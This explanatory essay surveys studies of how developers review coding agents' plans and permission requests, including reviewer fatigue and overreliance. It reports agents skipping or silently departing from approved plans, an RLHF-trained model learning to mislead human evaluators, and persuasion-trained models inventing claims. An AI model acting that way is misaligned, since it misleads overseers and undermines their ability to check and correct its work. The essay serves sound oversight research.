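Before building Waypoint, a tool for reviewing coding agents' plans, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people about how they use such plans. Nine worked at large software companies. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or simply accepting them. One spent less than five minutes on a plan, and another read at most a page before accepting. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

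Interviewees often skimmed plans because they could undo the work later or expected to check the result instead. One who spent less than five minutes on a plan, for example, read the resulting code line by line. This is sensible as long as somebody does read the code. But another interviewee barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". Felder and colleagues cite interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues in which developers also assumed that agents would follow their plans, and so put less effort into code review. If people skim both the plan and the code, each time relying on the other review, nobody checks the work closely.

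People can also lose time by skipping part of a plan. One interviewee said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment.

Interviewees who did review a plan often checked whether the agent had understood the request, rather than whether its proposal would work. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had overlooked the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another interviewee said that some restrictions existed only "in someone's head". Comparing a plan with the request won't reveal a problem like this, just as comparing the online shop's diff with its description would not have revealed the forgotten basket page.

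The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks, so the interviews show that shallow review of plans happens but not how common it is.

### What an approval rate leaves out

HULA, a coding system deployed at Atlassian, prompts engineers to approve a plan of which files to change before it writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated.

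This figure could describe very careful engineers or very careless ones. Suppose HULA generates 100 plans, 18 of which have a serious flaw. One group of engineers finds all 18 and rejects them. Another group doesn't read the plans and rejects 18 for unrelated reasons, such as having changed their minds about the task:

| | Careful engineers | Careless engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound plans approved, out of 82 | 82 | 67 |
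| Flawed plans approved, out of 18 | 0 | 15 |
| Total approved | 82 | 82 |

Telling the groups apart requires knowing which plans were flawed, because a high approval rate may only mean that most of the plans were good. The merge rate in code review has the same weakness.

### Making a plan easier to question

Waypoint displays a plan in the developer's code editor, divided into parts. The agent has to list its assumptions and the evidence for each, explain its main decisions and the alternatives it rejected, and state how to check that each phase is complete. Waypoint collapses the details that only the agent needs. The developer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a criterion, and then send the plan back for revision.

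Felder and colleagues compared Waypoint with the ordinary plan modes of Claude Code and Codex. Their 16 participants were ten professional developers, four students and two researchers. Each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source program for saving bookmarks, using Waypoint for one and an ordinary plan mode for the other. The features were a trash folder from which users could restore deleted bookmarks and a way to arrange the bookmarks in a list by hand. None of the participants knew Karakeep's code beforehand. They worked on each plan until they believed the agent could carry it out alone.

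Reviewing and revising a plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it (p = 0.001). These times include the agent's work on revisions, so they overstate how long people spent reading.

Participants also made more requests with Waypoint. The researchers split comments and messages into separate points and sorted them by subject:

| Subject of the request | With Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
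|---|---|---|
| Tests or other evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How the agent should build it | 6 | 7 |
| Clarification | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Layout or wording of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| Managing the agent or the session | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of part of the plan | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 83 | 54 |

The total slightly exaggerates the difference, because eight of the Waypoint "requests" were expressions of approval. The first three rows are more informative: participants made 41 requests about testing, behaviour or implementation with Waypoint and 20 without it. However, they also spent a little over twice as long with Waypoint. The layout may have made them more attentive, or it may have given them more to go through and so made them take longer.

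Some requests added features that the assignment had not specified, such as deleting bookmarks from the trash after 30 days, so more requests don't necessarily mean that people found more faults. In seven of the 32 sessions, participants made no requests.

#### More willing to approve, but no better on the quiz

Participants were more willing to let the agent carry out the plan without further changes after using Waypoint (an average rating of 3.88 out of 5) than after using ordinary plan mode (3.38). The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but the researchers tested more than 20 questionnaire items separately and don't report correcting for this, so a result this weak could be due to chance. The evidence that participants felt more in control with Waypoint is stronger (4.13 compared with 3.25, p = 0.004).

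Fifteen of the 16 participants thought Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do. However, their scores on a three-question quiz did not differ significantly between the two tools. The quiz was a weak test, since only one question was about the plan and the other two were about Karakeep's code. With 16 people, it could easily have missed a real improvement. Still, the results leave open whether Waypoint made people more confident without making them better informed. Felder and colleagues cite research by Balepur and colleagues (2025) in which people did not reliably prefer the plans that helped them complete a task.

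Participants may have been right to be more willing to approve, because they had asked for more tests and corrected more of the plan. The experiment can't show whether they were, because the researchers did not plant any flaws in the plans and so could not measure a detection rate.

#### What happened to the approved plans

Felder and colleagues then had the agents carry out all 32 plans without human help. Every resulting program passed all the researchers' tests for its feature, as did 16 programs that the agents wrote without a plan. Neither Waypoint nor planning could have improved the test results, because the agents already passed every test without them.

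The tests covered the database and server but not what users see on screen, so an incomplete program could pass. One program from the ordinary plan mode passed every test even though the agent had stopped after the server work and left out the planned web and mobile changes.

The researchers also checked whether agents carried out 51 of the participants' requests about behaviour, implementation or testing that had made it into approved plans. Agents carried out 31 of 33 from Waypoint plans and 11 of 18 from ordinary ones. In one failure, a participant had asked the agent to compare the finished program with every requirement in the assignment. The agent added this step to the plan and the participant approved it, but the agent never did it.

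The comparison favours Waypoint, but better plan review may not be the reason. Waypoint also gives the agent special instructions for carrying out the plan and recording evidence for each criterion. The two sets of requests also differed. Six of the seven requests that agents ignored in ordinary plan mode concerned tests, final checks or working in small steps.

### When a plausible plan is wrong

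In an earlier experiment, researchers did know which plans were flawed. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) asked 248 people recruited online to use an AI assistant for six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, and carried out the tasks in a simulation. It presented a plan for each task, and participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome. The researchers had chosen the tasks so that three of the plans were flawed and three were correct.

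A random half of the participants could edit the plans. Independently of this, half could also check and change each action while the assistant carried out the plan. This made four groups. The table shows the results for the 63 people who could do neither, calculated from the paper's figures:

| Task | Researchers' verdict on the plan | Participants who trusted it | Correct results |
|---|---|---|---|
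| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, 86% of this group trusted a flawed plan and 87% trusted a correct one, so their trust gave practically no indication of whether the plan was sound. Some participants said the plans looked so good that they saw nothing to improve. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear, orderly structure made them convincing even when they were wrong.

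Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, because the researchers judged each plan by its content and format, and the assistant sometimes succeeded despite the flaws. For example, it paid the credit card bill correctly 78% of the time. The plan for Japan was correct, but the assistant usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request.

The currency task is the clearest case of misplaced trust. The participant wanted to buy euros in one transaction and sell dollars in another, but the plan put both into a single step. The assistant could perform only one action per step, so it always left one transaction out. The plan would look fine to someone who didn't know about this limit. The problem was a mismatch between the plan and the system that had to carry it out, as with the forbidden network connection in the Waypoint interviews.

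#### Letting people edit the plan

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Their edits significantly improved the currency plan, but the share of correct results for that task rose from zero to only 10% to 13%.

Editing made the television repair plan and all three correct plans slightly worse. The correct plans already had the highest possible score, so their average could only go down. But editing did harm in at least one task. The assistant set alarms correctly for 89% to 95% of people who could not edit the plan, depending on the group, compared with only 75% to 82% of those who could.

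People who could edit the plans were less confident in them, found the work more demanding and frustrating, and were no better at telling which plans to trust. Editing may have made them more doubtful without helping them find what was wrong.

Checking the assistant's actions as it worked clearly helped in only one of the six tasks, the trip to Japan. The share of correct results rose from 3–6% to 22–23% because some participants noticed that the assistant had picked an unsuitable itinerary. It may be easier to judge a particular itinerary than a plan to choose one.

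These participants had less reason to be careful than someone whose own money is at stake, because they were using a simulation and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan and each correct result. They were also not developers reviewing code they knew.

This experiment doesn't show that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust, although Felder and colleagues cite it as evidence for that claim. Every participant saw a plan, and measuring an increase would require comparing them with a group that used the assistant without seeing a plan first.

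Still, overlooking a bad plan matters. Felder and colleagues also cite an analysis by Liu and colleagues in which coding agents performed worse with a poor plan than with none.

### Asking people to question the plan

To get people to look for flaws in a plan, a tool can make them answer a question about it before they continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two such questions in an online experiment with 214 people, most of them not software developers. Each person reviewed plans and finished drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. GPT-4o had written them all in advance, so everyone saw the same ones.

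In three tasks, the plan had an error that carried over into the draft. One plan included a step that was inappropriate for the task, another lacked an essential step, and the third had some irrelevant steps.

After a first look at the plan and draft, participants did one of the following, depending on their group:

- **Assumptions:** They picked a step and said what the AI system must have assumed when planning it, either by choosing from a list or in their own words.
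- **What if:** They picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both:** They answered the question about assumptions and then the "what if" question.
- **No question:** They clicked a button to proceed.

Suppose an agent planning the online shop's delivery rule includes the step "compare the basket total with 50 euros". A reviewer who is asked what the step assumes might notice that the agent is using the total before discounts, while the shop's terms refer to the total after discounts. A reviewer who is asked what would happen if the step failed might correctly answer that customers would pay the wrong delivery charge, but that answer doesn't reveal the mistake.

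Participants then wrote feedback on the plan and draft. The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone accepted work that contained an error.

#### Better than "what if", but perhaps not better than nothing

Overreliance was lowest in the group asked about assumptions, highest in the "what if" group, and in between in the other two. Only the difference between the "assumptions" and "what if" groups was statistically significant (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). The paper shows the rates only in a chart, but its test statistics imply that these two groups differed by at most about 20 percentage points.

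Ghosh and colleagues conclude that asking about assumptions reduced overreliance, but their comparison doesn't establish this because the group asked about assumptions did not differ significantly from the group that got no question. Asking about assumptions may have helped, asking "what if" may have distracted people from the error, or both. The p-value is also too low, because each person judged three flawed plans and the test treated these judgments as if they came from different people.

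The researchers also ran a regression, a statistical model that allows for repeated judgments by the same person and for differences between tasks and participants. It predicted how often people in each group would judge a plan and draft correctly. Its results contradict the headline finding:

| Group | Overreliance | Accuracy, simple comparison | Accuracy, regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Lowest | Highest | 33% |
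| Both | In between | Second | 42% |
| No question | In between | Third | 52% |
| What if | Highest | Lowest | 58% |

In the regression, people asked about assumptions were the least accurate. Their odds of judging correctly were less than half those of people who were asked no question. The paper nevertheless describes the two analyses as consistent.

A likely explanation is that right and wrong judgments were swapped in the regression. The order of the four groups is exactly the reverse of that in the simple comparison. People were also less accurate in the simple comparison when there was an error to find, but more accurate in the regression. The regression also links open-minded thinking to lower accuracy, which would be surprising. Adjusting for personal differences should not reverse the results, since the researchers had assigned people to groups without regard to these differences.

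If the coding was reversed, the adjusted accuracy would be 67% for people asked about assumptions and 48% for those without a question. The regression would support the researchers' conclusion more strongly than the simple comparison does. But the paper doesn't mention such an error, and it gives two different p-values for the difference between these groups, 0.002 in one place and 0.33 in another. Correcting for all six possible comparisons wouldn't explain the discrepancy, because it would raise 0.002 to about 0.01 at most. Until someone reruns the analysis, the regression is not good evidence for either side.

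#### What people thought of the questions

People who answered both questions rated them more helpful than people who answered only one did, but were not significantly less likely to accept flawed work. Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference in ratings was not significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each question and also worked without one, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred "what if".

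Before they saw any question, five of the 12 people interviewed concentrated on the resulting draft, four read the plan first, and three used the plan mainly for reference. Both questions made people return to plan steps they had skipped, and often to the source material.

The experiment tested a slightly different task from approving a coding agent's plan in advance, when there is no draft to look at yet. People may read the plan more closely for that reason, but they can't use the finished work to discover what is wrong with the plan. The experiment's question about assumptions also came with possible answers written by GPT-4o, which may have pointed some people towards the error, much as the review comment led programmers to a second missing null check. A question without suggested answers might help less.

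### Approving one action after another

Agents may also ask for permission while they work, for instance before running a command or deleting a file. These requests are much shorter than a plan, but there can be many of them.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues surveyed software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. People may not notice or admit to carelessness, so the true share could be higher. Most respondents (77%) said they look more closely when an agent wants to write or delete something or gain additional privileges.

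Salerno and colleagues also cite a finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests. As with HULA's plans, this could mean that people approve without reading or that most requests are harmless.

An experiment by Yan, summarised by Salerno and colleagues, is more informative because it included actions that the agent should not have taken. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some could set rules in advance, and most of their rules required the agent to ask them each time. Letting participants set rules blocked fewer improper actions than having a person or an AI model review every action. Most improper actions that went ahead did so because a person had explicitly approved them.

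Frequent approval requests may also affect how people treat plans. One person Felder and colleagues interviewed had confirmed so many requests that pressing "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes" became a habit, and they stopped discussing plans with the agent. For this reason, Waypoint treats each assumption as accepted unless the user rejects it, rather than asking for confirmation. This saves effort, but the tool can't tell whether someone checked an assumption or never read it. Reviewers of agent-written code also approved more as they gained experience, although it is unclear whether they had become careless.

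Reading every request carefully would not solve the problem entirely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent asking to run a routine build command. If the program relies on malicious outside code, the command could also read the user's secret login key. The user sees only the command's name, which doesn't indicate that it could read the key.

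## Which code review findings carry over to AI-written plans?

Four findings about code review probably carry over to AI-written plans. Reviewers examine each part less closely when there is more to read, pay less attention to later parts, judge the work by the author's account of it, and may become more willing to approve it without understanding it any better. The percentages measured for code don't carry over, because plans differ from code in ways that mostly make flaws harder to catch. Approving a plan also guarantees less than approving a code change, because the agent may not follow the plan.

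### Do plans meet the same conditions?

Detection probably falls as changes get larger because reviewers have limited time and must connect more pieces of code. Both reasons seem to apply to plan approval. A developer who allows five minutes for any plan has a minute for each step of a five-step plan, but 15 seconds for each step of a 20-step plan. However, a 1,200-word plan takes about five minutes to read, so most people could finish it, which is rarely true of a 1,000-line change. Checking the plan takes longer. If one step is to "reuse the existing discount function", the reader has to open that function to find out whether it does what the plan requires.

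Attention fades towards the end of a change when reviewers follow the displayed order and then tire or stop early. Reviewers probably do this more with plans than with code. Many code reviewers choose their own order, but the steps of a plan build on one another, which is a reason to start at the top. One developer whom Felder and colleagues interviewed read no more than a page. Their tool, Waypoint, recorded how long each section of a plan was on the screen, so they could use data they already have to check whether later sections got less time.

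When a reviewer has no other account of what a change should do, they judge it against the author's description. Plans have an advantage here, because the person approving the plan has usually written the request and can notice if the agent misunderstood it. But a two-sentence request leaves most questions open, and the agent answers them in the plan. If the online shop's owner asks for free delivery from 50 euros and the agent plans to use the total before discounts, nothing in the request contradicts it, so the owner has to remember the shop's terms to notice whether it is wrong.

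Presentation can raise approval without raising understanding when people judge a proposal by how it looks and find out only later, if ever, whether they were right. The best evidence that this applies to plans comes from *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (Balepur, Shu and colleagues, 2025), in which 126 people answered multi-step maths and trivia questions. For each question, participants chose which of two AI-written plans they expected to help more. They then followed one of the two, picked at random, while the researchers measured their speed and accuracy.

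Participants preferred the more helpful plan less than 63% of the time, only slightly more often than chance. They did about as well with plans they had rejected as with plans they had preferred. They tended to prefer short plans that resembled the question, but neither feature predicted whether a plan helped. Because the researchers assigned the plans at random, this is good evidence that people can't reliably recognise a helpful plan by reading it. However, the participants carried out the plans themselves, and the questions were much smaller than a software task.

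These arguments lead to predictions that planted-defect experiments could test:

| Finding | Experiment and prediction | Result that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Less scrutiny of each part | Put the same flawed step in a 5-step plan and a 20-step plan. Fewer people find it in the longer plan. | People find it equally often in both. |
| Less attention to later parts | Put a flawed step that doesn't depend on the others first for half of the readers and last for the rest. Fewer people find it when it comes last. | Its position makes no difference. |
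| The author's account as the standard | Give everyone the same request and a plan with one step that conflicts with it. Half also get a summary that hides the conflict. Fewer people in this group find it. | Both groups find it equally often. |
| Approval without understanding | Show sound and flawed plans in a plain or a polished layout. The polished layout raises approval of both kinds, but not scores on a quiz about the plans. | The polished layout raises approval of sound plans only, or raises quiz scores. |

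A small study that finds no difference would not show that none exists. Researchers would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40%. No study of plan review so far has recruited that many people in total.

### Agents don't always follow the plan

A diff shows exactly what will enter the code base, while a plan is a forecast of what the agent will do. On this point, Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs, which now covers 21,120. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysis, which studied SWE-agent, a program that uses a language model to fix reported bugs. SWE-agent's standard plan has four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the code, and check the fix. This plan is only text in the model's instructions, and the program does not enforce it.

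The researchers scored how closely each run followed the plan:

compliance = ∛(coverage × order × fidelity)

Coverage is the share of the planned phases that the agent carried out. Order is the share of the planned phases that it carried out in the planned sequence. Fidelity starts at 1 and falls when the agent adds phases of its own. An agent that finds the code and fixes it, but skips both kinds of test, scores 0.5 for coverage, 0.5 for order and 1 for fidelity. Its compliance is the cube root of the product of these scores, ∛0.25, or 0.63.

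With three of the four models, the agent skipped between a fifth and a third of the planned phases on average. The fourth, Devstral-small, skipped almost none, but the plan may not have been the reason. It worked much the same way without the plan, and when the researchers told it to fix the bug before writing the reproduction test, it often wrote the test first anyway.

Some departures from the plan were sensible. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easy bugs and write it for hard ones. Other departures may occur because the model loses track of the plan among the error messages and file contents from a long run. Repeating the plan every five steps helped all four models fix more bugs.

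This study shows that an agent may not follow a written plan, but we can't infer from it how often today's agents abandon an approved plan. The plan was a general routine that SWE-agent's developers wrote for every bug, not a proposal for one task. The models are also well behind current ones.

Agents can follow a specific instruction very closely, at least for the next step. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave agents tasks where either of two pieces of information was useful to look up first, and changed only which one the plan put first. In retail tasks with one model, the agent looked up item A first in 91% of runs when the plan put A first, in 85% when there was no plan, and in 0.3% when the plan put B first. Across all the experiment's tasks and models, switching the order in the plan changed the share of runs that started with A by 60 to 99 percentage points.

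Removing the plan that put A first changed how often the agent started with A by only six points, because it usually started with A anyway. Someone who ran only that test would wrongly conclude that the agent ignores plans. But although plans could change the agent's next step, they did not reliably improve the outcome. When Li and colleagues let agents finish whole tasks, success rates with a plan were between 19 points lower and 8 points higher than without one. All the differences in the retail and airline tasks could be due to chance.

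In one case from Felder and colleagues' study, the agent only partly followed the approved plan. The participant didn't want the agent to edit 83 places in the code one by one, so the plan called for a shared component that all 83 would use. The agent built the component but used it in only one place, and edited the others individually across 34 files. Tests of the program's behaviour would not reveal this departure from the plan.

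Because the agent can depart from the plan, correcting a flaw in the plan doesn't guarantee that the code will be right. The agent may also notice a flaw that the reader missed and keep it out of the code, but readers can't count on that. Liu and colleagues also found that an incomplete plan did more harm than no plan, so agents evidently don't ignore all the bad parts. In either case, somebody still has to review the resulting change.

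### What the reader of a plan can check

A reviewer can run code before approving it, but mostly can't run a plan. The reviewer can check in advance whether the plan's premises are true, for instance whether a function exists, but can't check the rest until the work is done. Waypoint therefore makes the agent list the tests that the finished work must pass. The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 such criteria. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence, while the other 49 needed a person's judgment. Writing tests into a plan is useful, but it postpones part of the review and relies on someone to look at the evidence.

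Comparing a plan's summary with its steps is also a weaker check than comparing a description with a diff. An agent may write both the description and the code of a change, but testing the code can show that the description is false. A plan's summary and steps both describe work the agent hasn't done yet. Comparing them can reveal a step that the summary leaves out, but not a mistaken belief that both rely on.

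The worst flaws in a plan may be omissions, such as a forgotten basket page or a restriction the agent didn't know about. To notice these, the reader needs knowledge from outside the plan. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often reviewers contribute such knowledge when they review code. A program searched 92,042 comments on agent-written changes for the names of files, functions and other existing parts of the project. In 6.5% of the comments, the reviewer named something outside the change. For example, after an agent edited instructions for evaluating data, a reviewer pointed out that another function, defined in a file the agent hadn't touched, was more commonly used.

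The true share is probably higher, because the program misses many such references. They were more common in larger projects, with 35% higher odds for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Comments on human-written changes showed a similar pattern, so this weakness isn't specific to agents. Not every reference points to an omission, but the study shows that reviewers regularly use knowledge that the submitted text doesn't contain. Someone reading a plan needs the same knowledge, but has no code on the screen to remind them of it.

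It is still unclear whether people find omissions harder to spot than wrong steps. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) included both kinds of error, but each occurred in only one task, so any difference in how often people spotted them could come from the tasks.

Some differences favour plans. Correcting a sentence takes less work than correcting finished code, so readers have less reason to let a doubtful step pass. They can also question the agent and get an answer within seconds, instead of waiting hours for a colleague, though the answer comes from the same system that made any mistakes in the plan.

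### Length in words

A limit of 400 lines of code has no equivalent for plans, because a short plan can authorise a lot of work. "Move all orders to the new database" is seven words, but it could lead to thousands of lines of code and put every customer's order at risk. "Correct the spelling of 'delivery' on the basket page" is longer and changes one word. The number of separate decisions in a plan may be a better measure of how much there is to review, but nobody has tested this on plans.

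An AI agent can also write a long plan with almost no effort. A person needs hours to write ten pages, which discourages padding and suggests to readers that somebody thought about the task. An agent may have written its ten pages in a minute, and the reader still has to get through them. This makes AI-written plans harder to review than human-written descriptions unless someone limits their length. An agent can just as easily write a shorter version, though, and Balepur and colleagues' participants tended to prefer short plans. Long plans may be more convincing because of their length, but a short one may also win approval because it leaves out the difficult parts.

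### Training models on human approval

Developers often train language models on people's ratings of the models' answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If people approve plans that look sound but aren't, a model trained this way may learn to write them. Human authors want approval, but they don't adjust their style after each of thousands of ratings.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* gives direct evidence of this problem with code. In its 2024 experiment, RLHF made people approve more of a model's answers without necessarily making the answers more correct, and people's error rate in judging the model's programs rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. When the researchers trained the model with a more accurate reward, its answers became more correct and its wrong answers misled people far less often, so the fault was in what the training rewarded.

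AI systems can also talk people out of correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), two models that argued for wrong answers lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 and 17.5 percentage points compared with a control group. Cheng and You (2025) found in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* that reinforcement learning made even small models significantly more persuasive.

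*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) examines how training models to persuade affects their honesty. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical London criminal trials, each with a fixed list of evidence. Another AI model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The researchers rewarded the prosecutors almost entirely for raising that probability. With a sceptical juror, who started at 10%, one model raised the probability by 49 percentage points before training and by 86 afterwards. Its invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six over the same training.

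Not all of these inventions were deliberate. When the researchers later asked the models whether the invented claims were true, models with more training were worse at recognising that they were false. If the same happens with plans, asking an agent to confirm that its plan is sound would be a poor safeguard. But training for persuasion doesn't have to lead to false claims. Logical arguments also tended to persuade the juror, and the models behaved better when the researchers combined guidance on acceptable methods, a few good examples and penalties for bad conduct.

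The juror in this experiment was an AI model, and none of these four studies involved approving plans. Balepur and colleagues come closest. They tested six reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers during training. The reward models gave higher scores to the plans people preferred than to the plans that helped them, so training on such scores could make plans more attractive without making them better. It is unknown whether this has happened to the plans of today's coding agents.

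### One long approval or several short ones?

A made-up example shows what is at stake in splitting a plan. Suppose a plan has ten parts and one serious flaw, which is equally likely to be in any of them. The reader has a 50% chance of catching it in the first part. This chance falls by four percentage points with each further part, to 14% in the tenth. A reader who catches the flaw rejects the plan, and otherwise approves it. The chance of approving the flawed plan is:

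1 − (0.50 + 0.46 + 0.42 + … + 0.14) ÷ 10 = 1 − 0.32 = 0.68

If the reader stayed as attentive as at the start, the chance would be 50%. The decline in attention therefore adds 18 percentage points.

If the agent instead submits the plan in five pieces of two parts each, and the reader starts every piece with fresh attention, the chance of catching the flaw is 50% or 46%, depending on its position in the piece. The overall chance of approving the flaw falls to 52%. With ten pieces of one part each, the chance of approving it is 50%.

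This leaves out flaws that are visible only when parts of the plan are compared. For example, one step might store prices in cents and a later step might read them as euros, though neither step is wrong by itself. I assume that 30% of serious flaws are like this, and that the reader catches 20% of them when approving the whole plan at once, 5% when approving it in five parts, and none when approving it in ten.

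Repeated approvals may also make people less careful. If people were 10% less likely to catch a flaw with each approval, their chance of catching one would fall from 50% in the first piece to 45% in the second and about 41% in the third.

| Chance of approving the flaw | One approval | Five approvals | Ten approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every flaw is visible within one part | 68% | 52% | 50% |
| 30% of flaws show only across parts | 72% | 65% | 65% |
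| The same, and each approval is less careful than the last | 72% | 71% | 77% |

Under the most favourable assumptions, splitting the plan into five parts and approving each separately prevents about a quarter of the mistaken approvals. Flaws that span several parts remove more than half of this benefit, and people becoming less careful removes almost all of the rest. With both effects included, ten approvals do worse than one. Even if people stayed equally careful, five approvals would do worse than one if more than about half of the serious flaws could be seen only by comparing parts.

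We don't know which row of the example is closest to reality, because nobody has measured these rates for plans. Yu and colleagues found that people on GitHub approved more of agents' changes as they gained experience. Among people who reviewed more than one agent's work, approval rose by about nine or ten percentage points for each of Codex, Copilot and Devin. This would be consistent with reviewers carrying a habit from one agent to another, but the comparison is small, and all these agents may have improved.

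*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated a similar trade-off for approving single actions. In one version, the simulated reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. When the agent asked for approval of all 125 actions, 57% of the dangerous ones went ahead. When it asked about only the riskiest 64% of actions, 42% did. As in the ten-part example, this result follows from the assumption that people tire, so it shows only that asking for more approvals could reduce safety.

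### What to do when approving a plan

Limiting how much a person approves at once makes sense when a plan is too long to check in one sitting, but the evidence doesn't support any particular number of words or steps. An agent can meet a word limit by making its steps vaguer, which gives the reader less to check and leaves more for the agent to decide. It would be safer to limit the number of separate decisions and to split the plan into parts that have little to do with one another. Splitting is probably not worth the extra approvals when someone can already check the plan in a few minutes. Di Biase and colleagues found no gain in defect detection from splitting a change that took about 15 minutes to review.

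Reading the request before the summary gives the reader a standard for judging the plan that the agent didn't write. It should help most when somebody else made the request, or when the reader made it days ago. But many requests are too brief to settle the important questions, and sometimes the mistake is in the request itself. In the shop example, the terms of sale would be a better standard than the owner's request. Nobody has tested whether the reading order affects what people find in a plan, so the main reason to read the request first is that it takes very little time.

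Slightly more evidence supports listing assumptions separately. Felder and colleagues' participants felt better able to judge a plan's assumptions with Waypoint, which lists them, than with ordinary plan mode (an average of 3.81 out of 5 versus 3.13). In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people who had to answer a question about the plan's assumptions were more likely to change their rating of the work than people who got no question. This difference was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, and a changed rating isn't necessarily a better one.

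The main objection to such a list is that an agent can't list an assumption it doesn't know it is making. Waypoint has the agent reread its finished plan for hidden assumptions, but the agent may miss the same ones again. A neat list could also reassure readers that nothing else needs checking. The list should therefore include what the agent could not inspect, as Waypoint's plans do. A line such as "I had no access to the network rules" would have given the developer with the forbidden connection a reason to look them up.

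The hardest recommendation to apply is varying the order so that the same part doesn't always come last, because the steps of a plan often make sense only in sequence. Readers could go through the plan once in order, then start their detailed check with the step that would be hardest to undo, such as deleting customer data. If two people review the plan, one could start the detailed check with the last section. That would spread their attention more evenly, but it takes a second person's time, and the benefit is untested.
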